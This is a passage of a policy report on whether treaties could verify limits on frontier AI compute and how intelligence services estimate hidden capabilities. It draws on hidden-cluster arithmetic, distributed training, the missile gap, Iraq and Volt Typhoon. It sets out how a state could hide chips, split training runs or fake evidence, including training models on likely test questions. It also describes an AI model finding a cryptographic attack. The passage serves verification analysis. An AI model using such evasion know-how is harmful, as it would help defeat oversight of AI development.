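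*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that data centres also depend on cooling technicians and hardware vendors, who might notice a secret site without knowing what it was for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit researchers for a covert project. Few governments would let a rival run such operations on their territory, so the operations would mainly help a state police its own companies.

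### A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose a state secretly installs 10,000 chips. A training run that needs C operations, on N chips that can each do f operations per second and spend a share u of that capacity on useful work, takes

T = C/(N·f·u).

If each chip and its share of the server draw w watts, and cooling multiplies the total by k, the power draw is

P = N·w·k.

For the H100, Parshall uses f = 1.98 × 10¹⁵, u = 0.4, w = 1,000 and k = 1.6. On the same assumptions, Nvidia's newer B200 does about 2.25 times as much work and draws about 1,430 watts.

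| | 10,000 H100s | 10,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Power, with cooling | 16 MW | 23 MW |
| Time for 10²⁴ operations | 1.5 days | 16 hours |
| Time for 10²⁵ operations | 15 days | 6.5 days |
| Time for 10²⁶ operations | 146 days | 65 days |
| Time for 10²⁷ operations | 4 years | 1.8 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four treaty proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The hidden cluster would exceed the lowest limit in less than two days, but would take years to exceed the highest.

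Such a cluster is tiny beside the largest data centres. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, first at about 946 MW. By the November update of its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had overtaken it at about 1,037 MW. The hidden cluster would draw 10 or 14 MW, which is 1.0 or 1.4 percent of New Carlisle's figure and 1.1 or 1.5 percent of Colossus 2's. All these figures exclude cooling.

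The hidden cluster is also small compared with the errors in such estimates. About 80 percent of the time, Epoch AI's figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true one, so the uncertainty about New Carlisle alone amounts to hundreds of megawatts. Epoch's *AI data centers updates* records that in November it lowered its estimate for Horinger from 184 to 170 MW, a correction as large as the entire hidden cluster.

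The state could put its chips in a separate building, but it would have to disguise the cooling, because a 16 or 23 MW site is large enough for satellites to detect well. Hiding the chips inside a very large declared data center may be easier. Exposing them there would require measuring the site's power use to within about 1 percent, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that outside sensors will suit situations where fairly large errors are acceptable.

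The state could also split up the cluster. Chips in an ordinary training run exchange results constantly, so they need to be close together. In distributed training, small groups of chips run separately and exchange results only occasionally, so the groups can be in different cities. The draft treaty would require registration for groups of 16 H100s or more, unless their total memory is small enough. A group of about that size draws 26 kilowatts with cooling, and the state would need 625 such groups.

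Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask such a group. If inspectors picked sites at random and never missed any chips, they would need about 1,100 visits for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 625. Spread over two years, the period Parshall uses, that is a modest number compared with the roughly 30,000 inspections that OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, makes each year. But if the state wanted only 10²⁶ operations, it would finish in 146 days, and by then the inspectors would have had only about a 45 percent chance of finding anything. Daley calls it "information, not a warning" to catch a run after the owner has copied the model.

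Splitting a run also makes things harder for the cheat, because each group of chips has to hold a complete copy of the model and the draft treaty limits the memory of unregistered groups. Parshall calculates that this limit raises the number of 16-chip sites needed for a two-year run of 10²⁷ operations from about 1,300 to nearly 34,000. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that $31 million of unmonitored hardware would be enough to exceed the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but that exceeding the one in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, would take $3.8 billion. Developers have little reason to spend that much now, though a determined state might. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, the largest runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

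### When compute and capability come apart

Even if inspectors knew the size of every training run, they would know only roughly what the resulting models could do, and the relationship between compute and ability changes every year as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ operations today, the hidden cluster of B200s needs 650 days to produce it. It would need 72 days after two years of progress at the slowest estimated rate, or 11 days after one year at the fastest. A treaty would have to keep lowering its compute limit to cover the same ability, and would be unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to produce it.

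Users can also make a model more capable after training by giving it more tools or compute when it runs, for example by having it try a problem many times. If a model finds a working exploit in 2 percent of attempts, 100 independent attempts have an 87 percent chance of producing at least one, and the user can find it by testing each result. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that models trained below a legal threshold can reach frontier-level abilities through such techniques. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that when a model stops improving with more compute, the cause may be a time limit in the test. Even an inspector who tests the model directly can therefore underestimate its abilities.

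Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need to train it. The 2.4-terabyte Alibaba model mentioned earlier would just fit in the memory of 30 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each, though in practice the thief would need somewhat more. Thirty of these chips, with cooling, draw about 48 kilowatts, about as much as 40 American homes.

Armed forces can also adapt a general model by training it a little further on specialised data, which is called *fine-tuning*. The draft treaty would prohibit fine-tuning that uses more than 10²³ operations. Sixteen H100s could perform that many in three months, and the 10,000-chip cluster could do so in three and a half hours. Many military uses would need fewer operations. A small model can recognise tanks, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concedes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military tasks.

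### The attack on HAWK

HAWK, a signature scheme, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found, developed and checked a better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage fees. The one researcher who worked with the model mostly managed the project and was not an expert in the relevant mathematics. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million.

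The attack did no practical damage, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the attack was still too slow against larger keys. But a state that made a similar discovery could have kept it secret and hoped the standard would be adopted. The state might not have needed an exceptional idea, since *some notes about anthropics new results* observes that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics and mostly extended well-known tools.

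The price gives a rough upper limit on the hardware involved. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and all $100,000 went on chips, it would pay for about 830 of them for 60 hours. With cooling, they would draw 1.3 MW, about a thousandth of New Carlisle's power, and perform at most 1.4 × 10²³ operations, about one seven-thousandth of a 10²⁷-operation training run. The true figures were probably lower, since usage fees also cover other costs. A model can do such work on servers that are also handling requests from thousands of other users, so a meter designed to detect the regular pattern of training would register nothing unusual.

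Inspectors might have noticed the earlier training of Mythos Preview, which presumably took far more compute. They would have learned that Anthropic was training a large model, but not that it would be good at breaking signature schemes.

### What compute monitoring could warn of

Large new training runs are the best target for monitoring, and the growth of data centres is making them easier to see in one respect. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Outsiders can already compare sites, and Epoch estimates that Horinger has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If a rival began building something ten times larger, other governments would probably have months of notice before it trained a model there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes such notice as the realistic purpose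 of monitoring, because it would give states time to prepare defences against the newest abilities before those abilities spread to smaller clusters. The monitoring data could also expose secrets, so each state would have to weigh that risk against the value of early notice.

The same system would miss a stockpile of exploits and most fine-tuning. It would probably miss the AI that found the exploits if that AI ran on ordinary commercial servers. It would also miss a drone that chooses its own targets with a small model on its own chip, even if the army flying it had declared all its data centres.

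## How do intelligence services estimate a capability they cannot see?

No treaty yet lets governments monitor one another's chips, and even a good monitoring system would miss most exploits. Intelligence services therefore have to estimate what a rival's software can do from indirect evidence. They look for things that usually accompany a capability, such as a new data centre or an engineer who talks too freely about work.

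### Clues and how to spoil them

| Evidence | What it suggests | How a state can fake or suppress it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | How much AI the state could train and run | Buy through front companies, smuggle chips or rent them abroad |
| Construction | That a large site exists, and roughly how large | Work inside a commercial data centre, or split the work among small sites |
| Hiring | Which skills a unit or company wants | Recruit privately or through contractors; advertise jobs that do not exist |
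| Publications | What researchers understood a year or so ago | Classify the best work and keep publishing harmless results |
| Procurement notices | What the armed forces want to buy | Buy through secret channels; post notices for decoy projects |
| Tests of released models | What one version can do in the tester's set-up | Release a weaker model, or train a model on likely test questions |
| Intercepted communications | Plans and problems in the participants' own words | Encrypt messages, meet in person or stage conversations for the listeners |
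| Human sources | Purposes that no sensor can detect | Limit who knows; send false defectors |
| Captured tools | What the operators had, and how skilled they are | Use old or bought tools for routine work and save the best |

Some of this evidence costs much more to fake than the rest. A government can quickly invent a procurement notice, but a decoy data centre with real cooling and power use is expensive. Hiding a capability often costs less than faking one, but it can also leave evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on it in secret.

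Frontier AI requires so many chips and buildings that it provides several of these clues at once. An exploit team may consist of a few dozen people with ordinary computers, so analysts depend mainly on intercepts, human sources and captured tools. Captured tools are a biased sample, because they are the ones a state was willing to risk. A rival that spies with outdated exploits and saves its best for a war will look weaker than it is.

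States also exaggerate their capabilities. Jensen and colleagues describe how China and Russia selectively disclose advanced weapons to make rivals revise their military assessments, so an analyst who sees a new system on parade has to consider why the state chose to show it.

### How much does finding nothing prove?

Suppose an intelligence service thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival has a secret programme for attacking power grids. The service searches and finds nothing. For simplicity, assume it never raises a false alarm.

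Out of 1,000 rivals like this one, 300 would have a programme and 700 would not. If the service finds 90 percent of real programmes, it misses 30, so 30 of the 730 rivals that look clean have a programme, or about 4 percent. If concealment cuts its success rate to 20 percent, it misses 240, and 240 out of 940 is about 26 percent. In general, if p is the estimate before the search and d is the chance of finding a real programme, the estimate after finding nothing is

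p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

| Chance of finding a real programme | Programmes missed, out of 300 | Estimate after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 4% |
| 50% | 150 | 18% |
| 20% | 240 | 26% |
| 0% | 300 | 30% |

An analyst rarely knows d, the chance that a search would find the capability if it existed. If values of 90 percent and 20 percent seem equally likely, the estimated probability that the capability exists is about 16 percent after an empty search. More searching helps only if the new searches could succeed where the old ones failed. Ten independent searches, each with a 20 percent chance of success, would lower the estimate to about 4 percent if they all found nothing, but ten passes over the same networks with the same sensors may lower it little more than one pass would.

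This estimate affects whether a government prepares for an attack. Suppose that preparing costs 10, that an unprepared country would lose 100, and that a rival with the capability would certainly use it. Preparing makes sense if the chance that the rival has a programme is above 10 percent. The government would therefore do nothing at 4 percent and prepare at 26 percent, even though its spies have found nothing in either case. A reasonable planner can thus end up preparing for the worst case. If the preparations are also secret, the rival has the same difficulty estimating them.

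But the arithmetic also means that, however well a rival hides things, an empty search should never raise the estimate above the original 30 percent, and analysts have sometimes forgotten this.

### The missile gap

In late 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the CIA expected the Soviets to have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960. US Air Force intelligence expected 500. By early 1960 the CIA had lowered its forecast to 36 by the end of that year. The true number was two, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and the United States never had fewer missiles than the Soviets during the supposed gap.

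One cause of the missile gap scare was that politicians read estimates of how many missiles the Soviets could deploy as forecasts of how many they would. The Defense Department only began reporting a probable number in January 1960. Khrushchev added to the alarm by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power.

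The other cause was geography. In April 1960 a working group from the CIA, the National Security Agency and the armed services concluded that the Soviets had only one operational site for these missiles, at Tyuratam. The official estimate at the time was that 35 missiles would be on launchers by the middle of that year. The group was close to the truth, but most of its evidence was that nobody had found other sites, at a time when most of Siberia had not been photographed. One of the papers in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* admits that the agency did not know how many missiles the Soviets had, and that the Soviets were doing everything they could to hide the number.

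Satellites eventually settled the matter. Day's *Of myths and missiles* recounts that the first successful CORONA spy satellite mission, in August 1960, narrowed the range of estimates. Only a mission in late 1961 proved that there were no missile fields in the unexplored parts of Siberia. In terms of the earlier calculation, d was finally high enough that finding no missiles was meaningful evidence that there were none.

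A camera could eventually cover all of Siberia, but no sensor can cover every computer on which a rival might keep an exploit, so an imagined gap in cyber weapons could last much longer than the missile gap did. The same confusion between "could" and "will" arises with AI. Chip counts indicate how large a model a country could train, and a hurried reader may take that as a forecast.

### Soviet biological weapons

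Western governments underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the convention banning such weapons, a few months after its leaders approved a massive expansion of the programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) counts 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight standby plants. Together the standby plants could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of receiving the order.

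Part of the Soviet biological weapons programme was run by Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation. Western governments became suspicious in 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The West learned how big the programme was only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its leading institutes, defected to Britain.

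Even then, Soviet leaders went on denying it, though American and British officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Internal documents published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that Soviet officials were also lying to one another, including to President Mikhail Gorbachev. Eavesdropping on conversations in the Kremlin might therefore have picked up some of the same falsehoods that diplomats were hearing.

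Pasechnik's defection shows how much one insider can add to years of suspicion. But such a source has limits, because even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know about high-level decisions. A defector from a software programme could similarly describe the tools in detail without knowing when the government meant to use them.

Commercial data centres are a close AI equivalent of the standby plants. A government with little military AI today might have plenty of data centres that it could take over in a crisis, so an accurate count of its present systems would badly understate what it could have a year later.

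### Iraq

American analysts both underestimated and overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes. In November 1990 they judged Iraq unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, partly because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they learned that the nuclear programme was much larger than any intelligence service had thought.

That surprise influenced their work for the next decade. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but they could not tell whether it had already started. By October 2002 most agencies had concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They also believed that it had biological weapons and probably had chemical weapons, up to 500 tons.

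All of this was wrong. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a US presidential commission's report, says analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq at first, given its history. But over time they came to presume that Iraq had the weapons, and required evidence that it did not. Some treated contrary information as a sign of successful concealment. This breaks the rule from the arithmetic, because it lets an analyst become more certain after finding nothing.

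The most important evidence for an Iraqi nuclear programme was a purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes. The tubes could have gone into centrifuges for enriching uranium, but they had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, but analysts called this a cover story.

The tubes should have counted for little, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the chance that Iraq had a nuclear programme was 30 percent before anyone saw the tubes. Suppose also that Iraq was 90 percent likely to buy such tubes if it had a programme and 80 percent likely if it did not, because it wanted them for rockets anyway. The purchase then raises the estimate only to about 33 percent. Evidence for a software programme is often similarly weak. A purchase of 10,000 AI chips fits a plan to improve a shopping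 website almost as well as it fits a plan for military AI.

Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission also criticised the president's daily intelligence brief, in which repeated reports on one topic could look like confirmation even when they all came from the same source. Analysts of AI run the same risk when several news outlets and think tanks repeat one leaked test score.

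### Testing a rival's models

Analysts of Chinese AI have an advantage that analysts of Iraq lacked, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of these, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found it to be the most capable model yet from a Chinese developer, though still behind the leading American models.

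In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. On a public mathematics test, DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent and the American GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private software test that CAISI had written, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

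Developers can choose which results to publish, and public test questions can leak into a model's training data. CAISI guarded against both problems by including some private tests and choosing the full set in advance. These steps also partly address concerns about CAISI's neutrality, since its parent department has an interest in American companies. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on cloud-based chips and reproduced one of the developer's own results to check its set-up.

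The eight-month figure compares only models that companies had released. What matters for a military estimate is the lag between the best models each side actually has, and that depends on how long each side keeps a model before releasing it. Call these periods h(US) and h(China). If the periods and the lag between released models stay constant, then

lag between internal models = lag between released models + h(US) − h(China).

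If American companies held models back for six months and Chinese companies for one, the true lag would be 13 months, but it would be only three if American companies waited one month and Chinese companies six. CAISI's tests can't distinguish between these cases.

Tests of hacking ability also leave room for doubt. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, failed to produce a complete exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models succeeded in an average of 20. Yet Kimi K3 completed the simulated 32-step network attack once in ten attempts.

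The samples are small. A model with a 2 percent chance of success on each task would fail all 41 about 44 percent of the time, and a state with plenty of computing power could try thousands of times. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.3 to 45 percent. The testers gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error than other models because its overall cyber score came from a single set of tasks. They needed the companies' cooperation to test the closed American models with safeguards switched off, and a foreign government is unlikely to get the same help.

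None of these assessments measures military AI. A Chinese command system might start from a public model, but its value in war would depend on the army's own data, the model's additional training, the tools connected to it and how much officers trusted it. Analysts have to return to procurement notices, intercepts and human sources to learn about these factors, and those sources have all the problems listed in the first table.

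### What laboratories keep to themselves

In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, much of the information a foreign intelligence service would want about the company. This included data on training methods, computing power and the test scores of internal models, as well as access to staff for interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

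Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an outsider who saw only public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Evidence from the internal models ruled that out.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. However, it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

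Anthropic's public statements had been true but not very informative. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which could have meant 1.3 as easily as 1.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which the central estimate was just under 2 and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

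The range of 1.3 to 3 is wide for people with this much access. A year at 1.3 times the old pace brings about 16 months of progress, and a year at 3 times brings 36. The 20-month difference is more than twice the lag CAISI measured between China and the United States. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a spy who stole all of it would still be uncertain.

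These events are relevant to a disagreement in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI breakthroughs to stay fairly visible because companies have strong economic reasons to publicise them. They also expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time. Kreps argues that developers hide meaningful progress in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, where outsiders struggle to assess it.

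Kreps disagrees with Vaynman and Volpe less than it seems. In arguing for faster AI development, she assumes that governments can see some signals, such as published test results and the size of training runs. Vaynman and Volpe accept part of her point when they warn about military work behind a commercial front. One of their examples of openness is Anthropic's announcement in 2024 that it had put a model into a Top Secret environment for the US nuclear security agency. Outsiders learned that this work existed but could not observe it.

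So far the evidence supports Vaynman and Volpe on whether major advances become public, at least those made by companies that want customers, but it supports Kreps on the details a rival would need for a forecast, especially how soon the next model will arrive. If a government ordered its laboratories to stop releasing models, Vaynman and Volpe's assumption would be weaker, and the government's rivals could no longer test the best models themselves.

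### Distortions at home

Some errors come from the interests of the people making the estimate. During the missile gap, the Air Force benefited from high estimates of Soviet missiles, and its projections were consistently higher than those of the other services. The Arms Control Association notes that governments also hire companies to assess foreign threats that those companies could win contracts to counter. It is hard to prove that such interests changed a particular estimate.

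AI companies also have reason to exaggerate. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns the leader in an AI race against overselling the military potential of advanced AI, because an insecure rival may believe it. He doubts that Washington could moderate expectations even if it tried, since companies and individuals seeking investment have louder voices. A foreign analyst therefore has to discount the companies' claims without dismissing them, because scepticism can produce errors too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial speed-up at Anthropic.

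Intelligence services can misjudge a capability even when nothing rewards them for doing so. The commission on Iraq found no evidence of political pressure on analysts, and blamed thin intelligence and poor methods.

Secrecy between agencies also causes problems. After the United States ended its biological weapons programme in November 1969, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that it was continuing in secret. The CIA and the National Security Council did not learn of this operation until early 1971. Before the Iraq war, one agency had officially discredited a source, but nobody withdrew the source's report, and Secretary of State Colin Powell used it in his speech to the United Nations.

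*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* makes the same point about AI, arguing that internal secrecy keeps policy analysts from knowing how much their own side knows and from reliably judging classified claims. This is a particular problem with exploits, since an analyst without clearance for American exploits has nothing to compare a rival's with, while one who has clearance may assume that the rival found the same flaws.

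Intelligence services can also easily make the mistake of judging a rival's AI programme by their own country's. American laboratories have relied on enormous training runs, so the US government may look for similar runs in China. It could then miss a group that reached the same ability with better algorithms and far fewer chips.

Soviet leaders seem to have made this mistake about biological weapons. They reportedly did not believe that the United States would be foolish enough to give up a working programme. The double agent's messages could only have encouraged that view, but Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that they did not affect the decision to break the treaty. Soviet intelligence did not find the supposed American programme in the two decades after 1971, but the Soviet programme continued.

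## Can an intrusion be traced to its author and purpose before it does harm?

Intelligence services learn more about a rival's software when they find it inside their own country's networks. They can then study the code and the intruder directly, but they still have to work out who sent it and why, sometimes during a crisis.

In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, the Defense Department discovered that someone was taking sensitive data from military networks. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, 2020).

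### How investigators build a case

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty at three levels, rather than a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or don't.

| Level | Main question | Typical evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | How did the intruder get in, and what did it do there? | Code, server addresses, working hours, language settings, mistakes | Hackers from the Chinese army ran their control servers during Shanghai office hours and switched them off for lunch |
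| Operational | What kind of operation is this, and who could run it? | Preparation needed, links to earlier attacks, help from insiders, regional politics | Stuxnet's makers needed Iranian-type centrifuges to test it on, which ruled out nearly everyone |
| Strategic | Who is responsible, and why? | The damage, rivals' aims, intelligence from outside the network | A theft of credit card numbers suggests criminals; a theft of military plans suggests a government |

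Attribution can start at any level, and findings at one level often send investigators back to another. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike noticed that the nickname "cpyy" kept appearing in a series of coordinated intrusions. Registration records linked it to a real name, and the name led to blogs and an online photo album. Pictures in a folder labelled "office" showed military hats and a building, which the researcher identified as the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army signals intelligence unit. No single clue would have been convincing, but together they pointed to that unit.

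Investigators are less certain about the political questions an intrusion raises than about the technical ones. They may learn from log files how an intruder got in, but they can rarely infer a motive from code. Governments with strong intelligence services therefore have an advantage over private companies. During Moonlight Maze, a long series of thefts from American military and research networks that came to light in 1998, analysts combined the forensic evidence with intercepts and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for new communications equipment. Eventually they attributed the operation to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

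Investigators usually report their conclusion with a level of confidence. American intelligence agencies distinguish confidence from likelihood. They use "very likely" for the chance that a judgement is true and "high confidence" for the quality of the evidence behind it. An agency with two weak sources that agree could say, with low confidence, that a government is very likely responsible. News reports often omit this distinction, which makes "high confidence" sound like proof.

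Governments also decide how much evidence they need before acting and how much to publish. In a 2012 speech, the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, described a destructive attack on Saudi Arabia's state oil company and, a few paragraphs later, mentioned Iran's cyber ambitions. Newspapers took this as an accusation, though Panetta had presented no evidence. In 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers and listed their victims and what they had stolen. Rid and Buchanan favour such openness because it makes an accusation more credible, lets outside experts improve the analysis and helps other potential victims defend themselves.

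Publication has a drawback, however, because it alerts the hackers. After a company exposed one Chinese group's activity, the group stopped it for 41 days and then kept it below normal levels until nearly 160 days after the report. The operators of a Spanish-language spying campaign dismantled it within an hour of exposure. Hackers also learn from published mistakes, so a government that publishes its proof in one case may find the next case harder to prove.

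Rid and Buchanan warn that in a crisis, political events may move faster than the investigation. They expect attribution to be worse when investigators have less time or the attacker is more skilled. They are reassured that attackers reliably make mistakes. But the published cases are the ones investigators solved, so these cases probably overstate how often attackers make mistakes.

### A false flag at the Olympics

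Working hours and language settings are easy to fake. An operator in one country can keep another country's office hours, set a computer to a foreign language or attack through foreign servers. In a *false flag* operation, attackers plant such evidence to implicate somebody else.

Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, according to American authorities. It used North Korean internet addresses to shift suspicion. North Korea was a believable culprit because American officials had already blamed it for hacking Sony Pictures.

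The hackers had also planted a clue in the code itself. Programs built with Microsoft's tools carry a hidden header that records which versions the programmer used. The header in the Olympic malware matched one from a North Korean group, but researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky found that it did not match the rest of the program. Somebody had copied it from a North Korean tool. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six GRU officers over the Olympic attack and others.

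A careful comparison exposed the forgery, but a government that had retaliated on the first evening might have hit the wrong country. Because false flags are possible, a government that did launch an attack from its own servers can also claim that somebody else was using them. In 2009 investigators traced GhostNet, a worldwide infiltration of government and business networks, to China, but they could not rule out that another state had run it from there to mislead them.

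### Volt Typhoon

An investigation can identify the author of an intrusion and still leave its purpose in dispute. Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that Western governments say works for the Chinese state. From mid-2021 it broke into infrastructure on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with major American bases. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), Microsoft concluded with medium confidence in May 2023 that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

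By February 2024 American agencies were more certain. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA and the FBI stated with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning itself for sabotage. They based this on their own investigations inside victims' networks, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The intruders had kept access to some of those networks for at least five years.

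The group usually entered through a flaw in a router, firewall or similar device. It then obtained an administrator's password and used it to copy the database that holds every user's scrambled password. After that it mostly used tools already on the victim's computers, so antivirus programs had little foreign code to catch. In at least some cases the hackers seem to have used stolen accounts only during normal working hours, to avoid triggering alarms.

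The agencies gave two reasons for thinking this was more than spying. The first was the choice of victims, because a water utility has few secrets a foreign government would want. The second was the intruders' behaviour. Once they had working passwords, they did very little except explore the network and return to refresh their access. In one case they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. They also tested access to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches. In one confirmed case they had reached one control system and could have moved to a second.

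This is strong evidence of preparation for sabotage, but much weaker evidence of what China has decided to do. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds between spying and preparation for sabotage, and thinks the observed behaviour is nine times as likely if the group is preparing. The analyst's estimate for preparation then rises to 90 percent. But the same behaviour doesn't help the analyst judge whether China plans to attack next month or only wants the option of attacking in a war over Taiwan, because both plans would produce the same quiet, well-maintained access.

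Other experts describe the purpose differently. Bamber and Shelley call Volt Typhoon an espionage campaign, but note the judgement that it was preparing to disrupt services in a conflict over Taiwan. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, that China's hacking apparatus serves both to gain leverage in peacetime and to cause havoc in war. If they are right, the access may be partly meant to worry Americans.

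China rejected the accusation. In May 2023 its foreign ministry called the first Western reports a collective disinformation campaign. In April 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group and that American agencies had invented the Chinese connection to win larger budgets. That October the center accused the United States of using a tool that inserts foreign-language text into code to frame other countries. The ransomware claim fits the evidence poorly, because criminals rarely keep access to a water utility for five years without demanding money.

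Volt Typhoon kept operating after it was named. The US government broke up a network of hijacked home and office routers that the group had used to hide its traffic. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, reports that the group then built a replacement, and that researchers had traced the operation over three years. According to Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, the group infiltrated hundreds of infrastructure networks through hijacked devices that it rotated rapidly. By the time a defender blocks one device's address, the intruder may already have moved to another.

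### The cybersecurity dilemma

In a *security dilemma*, one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too. Ben Buchanan's 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* argues that hacking creates an especially difficult version of this problem, because states break into one another's networks for several reasons and the victim cannot easily tell the reason for a given intrusion.

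One reason governments break into each other's networks is that a serious cyberattack takes a long time to prepare. A government that waits for a crisis before looking for a way into a power grid will probably be too late, so its planners want access years earlier, before any leader has thought about using it. Another reason is defence, since the best way to learn what a rival's hackers are planning may be to break into their computers. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the NSA did this to Chinese military hackers and used what it learned to protect American networks.

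Whichever of these reasons lies behind an intrusion, the victim finds only an intruder with a password. A cautious victim prepares for the worst, perhaps by breaking into the intruder's own networks to find out more. If the state behind the original intrusion discovers this, it has the same doubts. A defender facing Volt Typhoon can narrow the possibilities a little, because a state looking for foreign hackers' plans would have little reason to break into a water utility. An intrusion into a military network is harder to interpret, and nuclear networks are the most dangerous case.

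The dilemma explains why two states could fear each other without either wanting a war, but states can tolerate a lot of this fear. The United States has known about Volt Typhoon for years and has responded with warnings, repairs and operations against the group's infrastructure. The evidence therefore supports Buchanan's argument better as an explanation of suspicion than as a prediction of attack.

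### Punishing only the guilty

A state that cannot remove every intruder may try to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, but this deters less well if the state can't tell whom to punish. Baliga and colleagues show with a formal model that doubt about one attacker also affects how all the others behave.

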